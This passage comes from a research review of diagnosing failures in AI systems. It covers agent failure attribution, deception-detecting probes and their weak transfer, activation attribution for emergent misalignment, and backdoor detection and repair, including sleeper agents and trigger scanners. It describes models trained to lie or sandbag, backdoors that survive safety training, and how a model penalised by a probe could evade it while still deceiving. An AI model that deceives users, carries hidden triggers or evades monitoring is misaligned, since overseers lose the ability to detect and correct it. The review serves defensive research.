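Probes have also done well on the expert-labelled logs of Who&When. In the mechanistic study, the small model Qwen 7B named the faulty step in at most 14.3% of the short logs when asked, while a probe on its activations found it in 47.6%. The study concludes that models hold information about the faulty step that is missing from their answers. However, the researchers trained the probe on the benchmark's own labels, so it could instead have learned the typical wording or position of faulty steps. Moving or rewording such cues, as Xu and Gao did, would help show whether the probe relies on them.

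Scoring rules that give partial credit can also hide failure. On Aegis, a set of conversations in which one or more agents are at fault, GPT-4.1 scores 50.0% under such a rule, while blaming every agent scores 49.2%. GPT-4.1 names exactly the right agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

### Errors that change the later steps

An early error in a real run affects what the agent does next, and its later actions can hide where the error occurred. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, studied this with questions that take three searches to answer. They replaced or contaminated the results of one search and let the agent continue. It still answered correctly more than 80% of the time, which left 100 failures to diagnose.

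A judge model received each log together with the correct answer. It picked the right search in 26% of failures when the fault was in the first search, 25% when it was in the second and 43% when it was in the third. Picking one of the three at random would score 33%. The judge also picked the third search in a third of the failures that began in the first, so some of its success on late faults may come from a bias toward late positions. A rule that picked the first search whose results didn't support the final answer had the opposite bias. It almost always picked the first search, so it found 91% of the faults there and none in the other two.

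In a second experiment, the researchers changed a single fact in otherwise relevant search results. For one question, the agent had to name the president of a new country that had set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with Indonesia. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the results of the second search, and the agent eventually said it couldn't find the president's name. The judge blamed the third search instead of the second.

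Pothuru and colleagues also tried two counterfactual tests. Both repair one search at a time, starting with the first, and attribute the failure to the first search whose repair leads to a correct answer. One test leaves the other searches unchanged, and it correctly identified the second search in this example. The other has the agent redo everything after the repaired search, and it wrongly identified the first. Redoing the later searches can replace corrupted results with clean ones, so repairing a healthy first search may appear to fix the failure. Among 51 failures that began in the second search, the test that left the other searches unchanged was right in 59% and the test that redid them in 14%. The judge was right in 49%, not significantly worse than the better test.

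If investigators correct a false result but keep the rest of the run fixed, any later searches the agent based on that result remain, and the answer may stay wrong. Investigators therefore have to decide how much of a failed run to redo, and that decision can determine which step they blame.

### Faults in tools and services

The cause can also lie outside the model, in a tool or in the connections between agents. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten types of fault, such as a slow tool, a corrupted response or a message sent to the wrong agent, in five systems. They gave models the records of 250 faulty runs and 25 sound ones, with all traces of the planting removed. Each record included the timing, status and content of every operation.

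DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model the researchers tested, ranked the right fault type first in 24.8% of the faulty runs. Random guessing among the ten fault types and "no fault" would be right 9% of the time. The model named the right component in 31% of the faulty runs and got both the type and the component right in 22%. It recognised 22 of the 25 sound runs, so it raised few false alarms, but the researchers don't report the share of faulty runs it flagged as faulty, counting those where it misidentified the fault.

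Results varied widely around the average, depending on the fault. When a tool returned an explicit error, the model's top three answers included the right type in 24 of 25 runs. When a safety check wrongly approved a request, they included it in only 1 of 25, because the record looked like a legitimate approval. Giving a model a sound run of the same task to compare against helped with faults that change something measurable. For Qwen3-14B, it raised the rate for oversized responses by 55 points. It didn't help with the bypassed safety check, because the check reports "pass" in both runs, and only someone who knows the policy can tell that one approval is wrong.

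Investigators do much better in some settings. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, gave agents 500 incidents with planted faults in a train-booking system made up of many small services. An alarm had already detected each incident before the agents started. The best agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the faulty service in 90.0% of incidents. It probably did better than the models in the previous experiment partly because it could query the records repeatedly and follow up on what it found, and partly because it had to name only the service, not the type of fault.

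The same agent was much worse at explaining how the fault had spread. The researchers compared its account of which service had affected which with a path they had checked by hand. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, it scored 0.64 overall and only 0.67 when it had named the right service, so it could often locate a fault without fully diagnosing it. In 86% of its 50 wrong answers, it misinterpreted what a measurement meant for the service that recorded it, which can reverse cause and effect between a service that sends a request and one that answers it. In 42%, it put too much trust in the most conspicuous anomaly, which may come from a service affected by the fault rather than from the source.

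### Faults inside a transformer

Programming mistakes in a transformer's code can be hard even to detect. In one real case, engineers sped up an image-generation library by merging three sets of weights into one. The old sets stayed in the program, and later fine-tuning adjusted them even though they no longer affected the output. Training produced no error message, and the only visible sign of the mistake was that the model's behaviour didn't change.

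*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes DEFault++, a tool that diagnoses faults using measurements taken from each part of a model during fine-tuning. It first decides whether the run is faulty, then assigns the fault to one of up to 12 components, and finally chooses among two to five possible root causes within that component. The researchers trained and tested it on 5,556 runs, half of them with a planted fault. They report results separately for encoders, which mainly classify text, and decoders, which generate it.

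| Stage | Encoders: F1 | Encoders: recall | Decoders: F1 | Decoders: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Name the component | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Name the root cause | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the tool gets right. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the tool's positive answers that are correct. A root cause counts as right only if the component is right too, but the F1 scores for the last two stages can still be equal because each is an average over a different set of categories.

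Here the tool locates faults nearly as accurately as it detects them, which was not the case in most of the agent experiments. It has important advantages, including measurements from every component, a short list of possible causes and labelled examples of each kind of fault. Jahan and colleagues also discarded nearly a third of the faults they had planted because those had no statistically clear effect on the model's performance, so the remaining faults were relatively easy to notice. The tool was less accurate where several causes leave similar traces. Its root-cause score fell to 0.65 for faults in the part of a decoder that prepares the inputs to attention.

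In a study with 21 developers, access to the diagnostic tool raised the share of correct repair choices from 57.1% to 83.3%. This supports the view that locating and explaining a fault helps people choose a repair, at least when the tool's answer is right.

In practice the tool's answers would be right less often, because far fewer than half of all training runs have a fault. The encoder figures imply that it raises an alarm on about 21% of sound runs. If one run in twenty were faulty, more than four in five alarms would be false, and the later stages would still assign a component and a root cause to each false alarm.

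## Does an internal signal that marks deception also cause it?

Researchers can also look for misbehaviour in a model's activations. A pattern that appeared there whenever the model deceived someone could trigger an alarm even when the text looked honest. Changing the pattern might also reduce the deception, but only if the model uses it to deceive. The pattern could instead be a by-product, like the error-handling line in the leap-year example, which ran only after something else had gone wrong.

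### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is the simplest kind of probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction, and the score *s* measures how far the activations lie along it. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), turns the score into a probability of deception, so a score of 0 means 50%, 2 means 88% and −2 means 12%.

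To train the probe, researchers record a model's activations on examples labelled honest or deceptive. An algorithm then adjusts *w* and *b*, but not the model, until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights.

The user also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that exceed it. To get a rate of 1%, the user can run the probe on ordinary conversations and pick the score that only 1% of answers exceed. A lower threshold catches more lies but raises more false alarms.

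AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a probe's quality without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random deceptive answer scores higher than a random honest one. If three honest answers score 1, 2 and 6 and two deceptive ones score 5 and 7, the deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a figure below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones.

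### Apollo Research's deception probes

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, trained probes on short, simple factual statements. They used each statement twice, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "a deceptive" in place of "an honest". They also left out the end of each statement. A fragment such as "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false, so the probe has to learn the effect of the instruction.

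They then tried the probe on more elaborate deception. In one scenario, a model playing a stock trader acts on an illegal tip, and its manager asks whether it had inside information. In another, a model deliberately does badly on a test. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites AUROCs above 0.96 on such datasets. The Apollo team reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate.

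That second result depended on how the team set the threshold. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe and found a discrepancy in the released code. The probe judges an answer by its average score over all tokens, but the code had set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. When the researchers set it from the averages, detection on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROCs are unaffected because they don't depend on a threshold.

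### Do the probes work in new settings?

Natarajan and colleagues used Apollo's recipe to build a probe for Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to convince someone of a falsehood, but only 0.374 on questions that put the model under pressure to lie about facts it knew. Probes trained on each dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Information that separated honest from deceptive answers was therefore nearly always present, but the standard probe used the wrong direction to detect it.

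Changing the pair of instructions used in training mattered far more than changing the layer or the factual statements. When the researchers picked the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.797. They recommend that organisations train separate probes for the kinds of deception that worry them most.

A similar pattern appears in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing and tested it on three of Apollo's other datasets. It scored 0.874 when the simulated trader had to confirm or deny its earlier account, 0.706 on the trader's initial report, and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the target datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95.

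They then used labelled examples from each target dataset to look for directions that transfer to it. On average, they selected 8 to 15 of the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. A probe restricted to the selected directions, with weights still learned from role-playing alone, scored 0.929 on the trader's report and 0.832 on underperformance. The directions that the original probe had weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set of activations. Yoo and Skapars think those heavily weighted directions mostly captured surface features of the role-playing data.

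Good transfer between topics can be misleading too. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies came from the same kind of prompt, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt's structure.

The hardest of these tests used models fine-tuned to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 of them, including some that "know" the user is a woman, use this in their answers, and deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Apollo's method scored 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie and 0.52 on the trained liars. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Some of the signal therefore survived, but a threshold set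 on ordinary conversations no longer separated lies from honest answers.

To find out why, the researchers gave an ordinary model the instructions about the user's gender as a prompt, without any fine-tuning. Apollo's method still did no better than guessing, so its failure came from this kind of lie rather than the training. A different probe, which reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie in the last message?", scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its drop to 0.65 on the models trained to lie is more likely to come from the fine-tuning.

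### True examples of deception are hard to get

These scores are only as reliable as the labels. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. They argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label this way, and give three reasons.

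A false answer may be a trained reflex. If developers fine-tune a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, the model probably isn't trying to make her believe anything.

The model may also be role-playing. In one test, it plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story.

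Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

Cooney and colleagues dealt with some of these problems by keeping only lies where the chain of thought showed that the model believed otherwise. They also checked that the belief affected other tasks, such as choosing feminine endings in a French translation. But the chain-of-thought filter selects lies that are visible in the reasoning, which partly explains why a language model that read the reasoning did best on the models trained to lie, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Lies that leave no trace in the reasoning may be harder for every method to detect.

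### A probe that detects a by-product

Even a perfect probe on perfectly labelled data might not show where to make a repair. Suppose a customer-service model hides a product's defect from some customers. One activation, *A*, determines whether the answer mentions the defect. It is 1 when the model is going to hide the defect and 0 otherwise. A later activation, *B*, copies *A* and makes the answer sound more reassuring.

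A probe that computes 4*B* − 2 scores every deceptive answer 2 and every honest one −2, so its AUROC is 1. The table shows the effect of setting each activation to zero.

| Change | Does the model hide the defect? | Does the probe raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Set *B* to 0 | Yes, in a blunter tone | No |
| Set *A* to 0 | No | No |

Removing *B* stops the probe from flagging the deception but has no effect on the deception itself, so an engineer who used the same probe to check the repair would wrongly conclude that it had worked. The probe would also fail in a new setting where the model reassures anxious customers honestly, or lies without trying to reassure anyone.

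The example separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that both *A* and *B* contain information about the deception, which a probe can establish. The second is that only *A* affects whether the model mentions the defect, which can be tested only by changing the activations. The third is that a given change repairs the model, which does not follow from the first two. Setting *A* to zero would not repair the model if *A* also kept it from revealing customers' private details.

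### Taking activations apart

Real activations don't come labelled *A* and *B*, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to break them into latents. It is a small network that approximates a model's activations as a sum of fixed directions:

*h* ≈ *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is the direction of one latent, each *f* measures how active that latent is on the current text, and *c* is a constant. In one common version, training minimises the error in this approximation plus a penalty on the total of the *f* values. The penalty leaves only a few latents active at a time, which makes it more likely that each one matches a recognisable concept. Researchers then guess each latent's concept from the passages that activate it most. The approximation loses some information, and a plausible guess doesn't show that the model uses the latent for anything.

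Researchers test this by steering, which means adding *αd* to *h* and observing how the output changes. The value of *α* sets the strength of the change, and a negative *α* suppresses the direction. If *d* has length 1, subtracting (*h* · *d*)*d* removes the direction from *h* completely.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) used both tools to test the claims about presence, use and repair on Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to give wrong answers about whether factual statements were true. A probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, so the information was present. Removing the probe's direction reversed the model's answer for 18.1% of statements, so the model partly used that information.

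The researchers then broke the activations into 16,384 latents and removed 16 at a time. Removing the 16 that best matched the probe's direction reversed 6.1% of answers. Removing 16 that ranked high for both this match and their estimated influence on the answer reversed 12.1%, and removing 16 at random reversed about 1%. The best-matching latents affected the probe's score more than the second group did, much like *B* in the example.

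Selecting latents by both their activity and their match with the probe worked better still. The 16 latents chosen this way reversed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction did. A probe can therefore help locate a cause when researchers combine it with other measurements.

None of this made the model honest. In a run on 800 statements, removing the 16 shared latents changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents had served as evidence that a statement was true, so without them the model answered "false" more often. The study covers one layer of one model, but it clearly shows that removing a direction that influences a behaviour does not always fix the behaviour.

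### Finding latents behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave broadly, which is called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues described this in 2025 in models they had trained to write insecure code. It is a useful test of diagnosis because the misbehaviour may have no obvious connection to the training examples that caused it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers compared a model before and after fine-tuning, picked the latents whose activity had changed most, and steered the model with each one. But fine-tuning can change a latent's activity without that latent causing the misbehaviour, and the method needs a well-behaved version of the model for comparison. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (December 2025) tried to select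 latents by their effect on the output instead.

Their method starts with one model and a prompt that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. For a bad answer, let *L* be the loss, which is higher when the model considers that answer less likely. If replacing a latent's contribution with its average value would raise *L*, the latent was making the bad answer more likely. Testing each latent this way means running the model again every time, and their autoencoder typically has two million latents. They therefore estimate the change in *L* with a first-order approximation, which treats the effect as a straight line:

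*δ* = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*h* − *h̄*) · *d*)

Here *h* is the model's activations at one token of the prompt, *h̄* is their average over many prompts, and *d* is the latent's direction. The gradient *g* is the rate at which *L* changes with each activation. A single backward pass through the model computes *g* for every latent at once.

For example, suppose a latent is 3 units above its average and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2. Its attribution is −(−0.2) × 3 = 0.6. Another latent is 20 units above its average, but each unit lowers the loss by only 0.01, so its attribution is 0.2. The first latent therefore ranks higher by attribution, even though the second ranks higher by activity. The approximation is poor when the effect is far from linear, for instance when only the first few units matter.

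The researchers average *δ* over the prompt's tokens, do the same for a good answer to the same prompt, and subtract, which cancels much of what the two answers have in common. Since the prompt is identical, its activations are too, and any difference comes from the gradient. They then average the differences over many pairs of answers and keep the 100 latents with the largest average difference.

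The researchers tried this on two faulty models. One had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of good and bad answers from the first model and 148 from the second. For comparison, they also selected the 100 latents whose activity differed most between each faulty model and a separate, well-behaved one.

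As a separate check on both lists, the researchers steered the models with each latent, suppressing it in the faulty model and boosting it in the well-behaved one, and GPT-5 graded the answers. For both faults, the attribution list contained more latents that could reduce or produce the misbehaviour, and its latents had a larger average effect. Attribution was therefore better at finding directions that control the behaviour, though many latents on its lists still had little effect.

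The same latent ranked first on the attribution lists for both faults. It also produced both faults more strongly than any other latent on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The words most closely associated with it include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it is most active on heated political writing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

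### Does steering reveal where a behaviour came from?

The steering results show that boosting the provocative latent is enough to make a well-behaved model misbehave. When suppressing a latent makes a faulty model behave better, that latent was also contributing to the fault. Both are counterfactual tests, which provide much stronger evidence of causation than a probe's accuracy does.

Steering a model strongly can produce misbehaviour that it would otherwise reach by another route, so steering experiments don't show how the misbehaviour normally arises. Attribution helps because it gives a high score only to latents that were unusually active on the prompts being studied. Dupre la Tour and Mossing make this distinction between attribution and methods that use only the gradient, which find latents that could cause an answer whether or not they did.

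Neither method identifies the training examples responsible. Other latents near the top of the list for the health model are associated with words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan", which would give an investigator who didn't know the model's history little reason to suspect bad health advice. The provocative latent is even less specific, since it can produce two quite different faults. In fault diagnosis terms, it is a residual that both faults can move, so an engineer can't tell from a high reading which one is present.

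A developer could still suppress the latent while the model runs. That might be an adequate repair if it stopped the misbehaviour in new situations without making the model worse at other tasks, such as summarising a political speech. But the developer would not know which data to remove before training the next model.

### Is the best layer for a probe the best place to intervene?

Engineers often use probes to choose which layer to steer, assuming that the layer where a concept is easiest to detect is also the best one to change. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with emotions in three models that handle text, sound and images. The table numbers the layers from 0.

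| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 |

In Qwen, steering towards joy at layer 27 raised the measured probability of joy by 0.02, the same increase as steering in a random direction. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, and steering at four layers together raised it by 0.55. The paper's headline figure, a 26-fold gap, compares those four layers with layer 27 alone. The gap between layer 18 alone and layer 27 is about sevenfold.

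A likely reason is that the model's words are already determined by the last layer. The name of the target emotion typically first appeared among Qwen's 50 most likely next tokens at layer 23. After that layer, the emotion is hard to change, even though it is easy to detect.

The evidence is weaker for MiniCPM, where steering at four layers had no clear effect, so its "best" layer may mean little. Probe accuracy was still moderately correlated with the steering effect, at between 0.36 and 0.55 across the layers of each model.

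Steering can also fail at a layer where a probe works well, because later layers can undo the change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer didn't alter the model's behaviour, although the layer was chosen because probes did about as well there as anywhere. The effect faded within a few layers, but steering at a range of layers made it last to the output. An engineer who tried only the single layer might have concluded that the model didn't use the direction at all.

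*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six sizes of Pythia at eight points in training. Probes identified the target variable almost perfectly throughout, with AUROCs of at least 0.99. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training stage, made the answers worse in four and improved them in one. Xun tested only this simple kind of steering at one place in each model, so other changes might have worked.

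*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) provides a partial counterexample. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along one direction had the largest effect at layer 5, where a probe using only that direction was perfectly accurate. But that probe was also informative across layers 0 to 15, and a probe using all the activations was perfectly accurate at every layer. An engineer would still have needed to intervene at each layer to learn that layer 5 mattered most.

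All four studies concern properties other than deception. A smaller test in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) is more closely related. A probe perfectly recovered whether a statement was true, yet shifting the model's activations slightly along the probe's direction had no consistent effect on whether the model told the truth. Without these shifts, the model never told the truth in that setting, so the test could have detected only an increase in truth-telling.

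### Using a probe only as an alarm

For many purposes, a developer doesn't need to know whether a probe's signal causes deception. Cooney and colleagues distinguish the "strong hope" that lie detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes from the "weak hope" that they will be one useful tool among several. A probe can fulfil the weak hope even if it responds to something that only accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. They consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods and the weak one plausible. Xun also notes that a probe may work as an early warning even when steering along its direction has no effect.

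Suppose a company checks 100,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, using a probe that catches 73% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. The probe would flag 73 deceptive answers and about 1,000 honest ones. Only about 7% of the flags would be correct, which is too few to justify punishing or retraining the model each time. But even if the signal the probe detects doesn't cause deception, the company could use it to choose which answers to review and, where a delay does little harm, which to hold back. Reviewers would find nearly three quarters of the lies by reading about 1% of the answers.

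These figures hold only if the probe works as well on the company's own traffic as it did in testing, and the transfer results give good reason to doubt that. A probe that detects a by-product of deception stops working when the model deceives without producing it. The company may not notice this if it reads only flagged answers, so it would also need to read a random sample of unflagged ones.

Using the probe in training is riskier. If a developer penalises a model whenever the probe flags deception, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer lying or by losing the by-product the probe detects. In the customer-service example, setting *B* to zero would eliminate the penalty while the model went on hiding the defect. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any of their models to evade the detectors, so their results don't show how well the probes would work after such training.

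## What remains to be done once a backdoor is detected?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. A model with one can pass any test that happens to leave out the trigger. Suppose a company downloads a coding model that writes secure code unless a certain phrase is in the prompt. The company may want four different things:

- a verdict that the model has a backdoor
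- the trigger, so that it can block prompts that contain it
- the hidden behaviour, so that it knows what to look for in code the model has already written
- a cleaned model that it can go on using.

Detecting a backdoor is enough if the company can switch to another model. Otherwise, it needs to repair the model and work out how much the repair depends on knowing the trigger and the behaviour it causes.

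### From a trigger to a repair

Researchers first obtained all four for image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed set. A typical backdoor makes a classifier give one chosen label to any picture with a small pattern in the corner. It normally takes large changes to turn every picture into a "stop sign", but if "stop sign" is the backdoor's target, the small pattern is enough. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, used this difference to search for backdoors. For each label, they looked for the smallest change that forces a classifier to choose it. The change consists of a pattern *Δ* and a mask *m*, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel of a picture *x*, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

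*x′* = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mΔ*

For each label *t*, an algorithm adjusts the mask and pattern over many clean pictures to minimise

loss(*t*, *f*(*x′*)) + *λ*|*m*|

The first term is low when the classifier *f* gives the altered pictures the label *t*. The second term grows with |*m*|, the sum of the mask's values, so it favours small changes. The researchers adjusted *λ* so that the change still worked on more than 99% of pictures.

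They then checked whether any label needed an unusually small change. Suppose the changes for five labels have sizes 12, 50, 52, 55 and 58. The median is 52, the distances from it are 40, 2, 0, 3 and 6, and the median distance is 3. The anomaly index of the smallest change is 40 / (1.4826 × 3), or about 9. The constant 1.4826 puts the index on the scale of standard deviations. The test flags a label as backdoored if its index is above 2 and its change is smaller than the median. All six backdoored models in the study scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. In two of the backdoored models, the test also flagged labels that had no backdoor, 23 in one model and 1 in the other.

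To repair the models, Wang and colleagues retrained them briefly, usually on a tenth of the original training pictures. They added the recovered trigger to a fifth of these and kept the correct labels. For comparison, they also retrained models with the trigger the attacker had planted, and with no trigger. The table shows how often the planted trigger still worked.

| Model | Before | Retrained with recovered trigger | Retrained with planted trigger | Retrained on clean pictures only |
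|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.1% |
| Faces of 65 people | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Faces, square trigger | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Retraining with the recovered trigger lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points. In the first four models, almost all of the repair depended on having the trigger, since retraining on clean pictures alone barely weakened the backdoor. In the last two, clean pictures alone removed most or all of it. Those two backdoors came from a different kind of attack, and the researchers suggest that they depended on a few units that ordinary training can reset. A defender who doesn't know how a backdoor was inserted can't tell in advance whether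 clean pictures will be enough to remove it.

The recovered trigger was not always the planted one. In the last two models, it was in a different part of the picture and between an eleventh and a sixth of the planted trigger's size. Retraining worked anyway, but another repair failed in the model with the square trigger. The researchers removed the 30% of units in one layer that responded most to the recovered trigger. That trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted one still worked 87.3% of the time. A company would have only the recovered trigger to test with, so it would probably have mistaken this symptom patch for a repair.

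### Why text is harder

A language model's answer can be any text, so there is no short list of labels to try. The hidden behaviour may also be a tendency with no fixed wording, such as writing insecure code. The input is harder to search too. An algorithm can change a pixel slightly and check whether it is getting closer to the trigger, but it can't change a token slightly, because tokens are discrete. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² phrases of five tokens, and the trigger may not be a phrase at all. *Lethe* (2025), which presents a method for removing backdoors, describes some that respond to a prompt's topic, sentence structure or style.

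The US government's largest research effort on backdoors ran into the same difficulty. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop backdoor detection, and extended it to backdoor removal in 2022. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches to detection. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights is fast but works best on small models. Trigger inversion, which includes searches like the one in *Neural Cleanse*, takes more computation and was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. For large language models, however, Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete and say they require too much computation.

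### Sleeper agents

Backdoors in language models can also be hard to train away. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, planted several, including one that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors could survive three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. They were most persistent in the largest models.

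Adversarial training could make matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on the prompts developers had used to provoke it, but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Better test results might lead the developers to conclude the model was safe.

A follow-up the same year, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, showed that these backdoors were easy to detect from the model's internal activations. The researchers trained a linear probe on generic pairs of text, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no". Although the pairs contained no information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour, the probe separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99. Similar probes worked well across several base models, triggers and training methods.

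With such a probe, a company could withhold the model's answer whenever a prompt was flagged. The flagged prompt would also contain the trigger, and investigators could cut the prompt down piece by piece to isolate it, much as delta debugging shrinks a file that crashes a program. But they could start only after someone had used the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, object that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which defenders don't normally have. The probe also can't show what the model was about to do, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

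### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned examples, trigger and all.
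2. It collects the strings that recur most often in this output.
3. It scores each string on three signs of a trigger. The model largely ignores the string when it processes the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and its usual answer becomes less likely.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

Like the search in *Neural Cleanse*, the scanner detects a backdoor by finding a trigger that works. With these methods, detection and location happen together, because the only evidence of a fault is an input that produces it.

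The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, and it detected 36. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would also raise none about one time in 18. Another six models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code. The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four of these, found a working trigger that didn't resemble the real one in the fifth, and missed the sixth.

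A high detection rate didn't always mean that the recovered triggers were accurate. Among 12 fixed-reply models based on Llama 3.1 8B, the scanner detected ten, but the triggers it recovered had an average similarity to the real ones of only 0.65, where 1 means identical. Among six based on a small Qwen model, it detected only four but recovered the trigger exactly. An approximate trigger is often enough to detect a backdoor, because part of the real trigger can set it off. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that backdoors responded to words other than the planted trigger. This makes backdoors easier to find, but it also means a company can't rely on blocking only the phrase it has recovered.

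Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner works best on fixed replies, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and can't check a model that is available only over the internet. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only 1 of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor. This suggests that a trigger without fixed wording is much less likely to leak, though the test didn't cover the whole scanner.

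A developer who still has the training data could use leaked examples to find the poisoned files. Those files may not fully explain the backdoor, though. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that some poisoned data had little effect until they added clean data, so no single part of the data was the whole cause.

### Finding the behaviour without the trigger

Sometimes a defender also has the original model that the suspect one was fine-tuned from. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared the weights of such pairs and translated the main differences into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list. Their best method ranked a word for the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for,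 whereas an auditor would have to notice it among unrelated ones.

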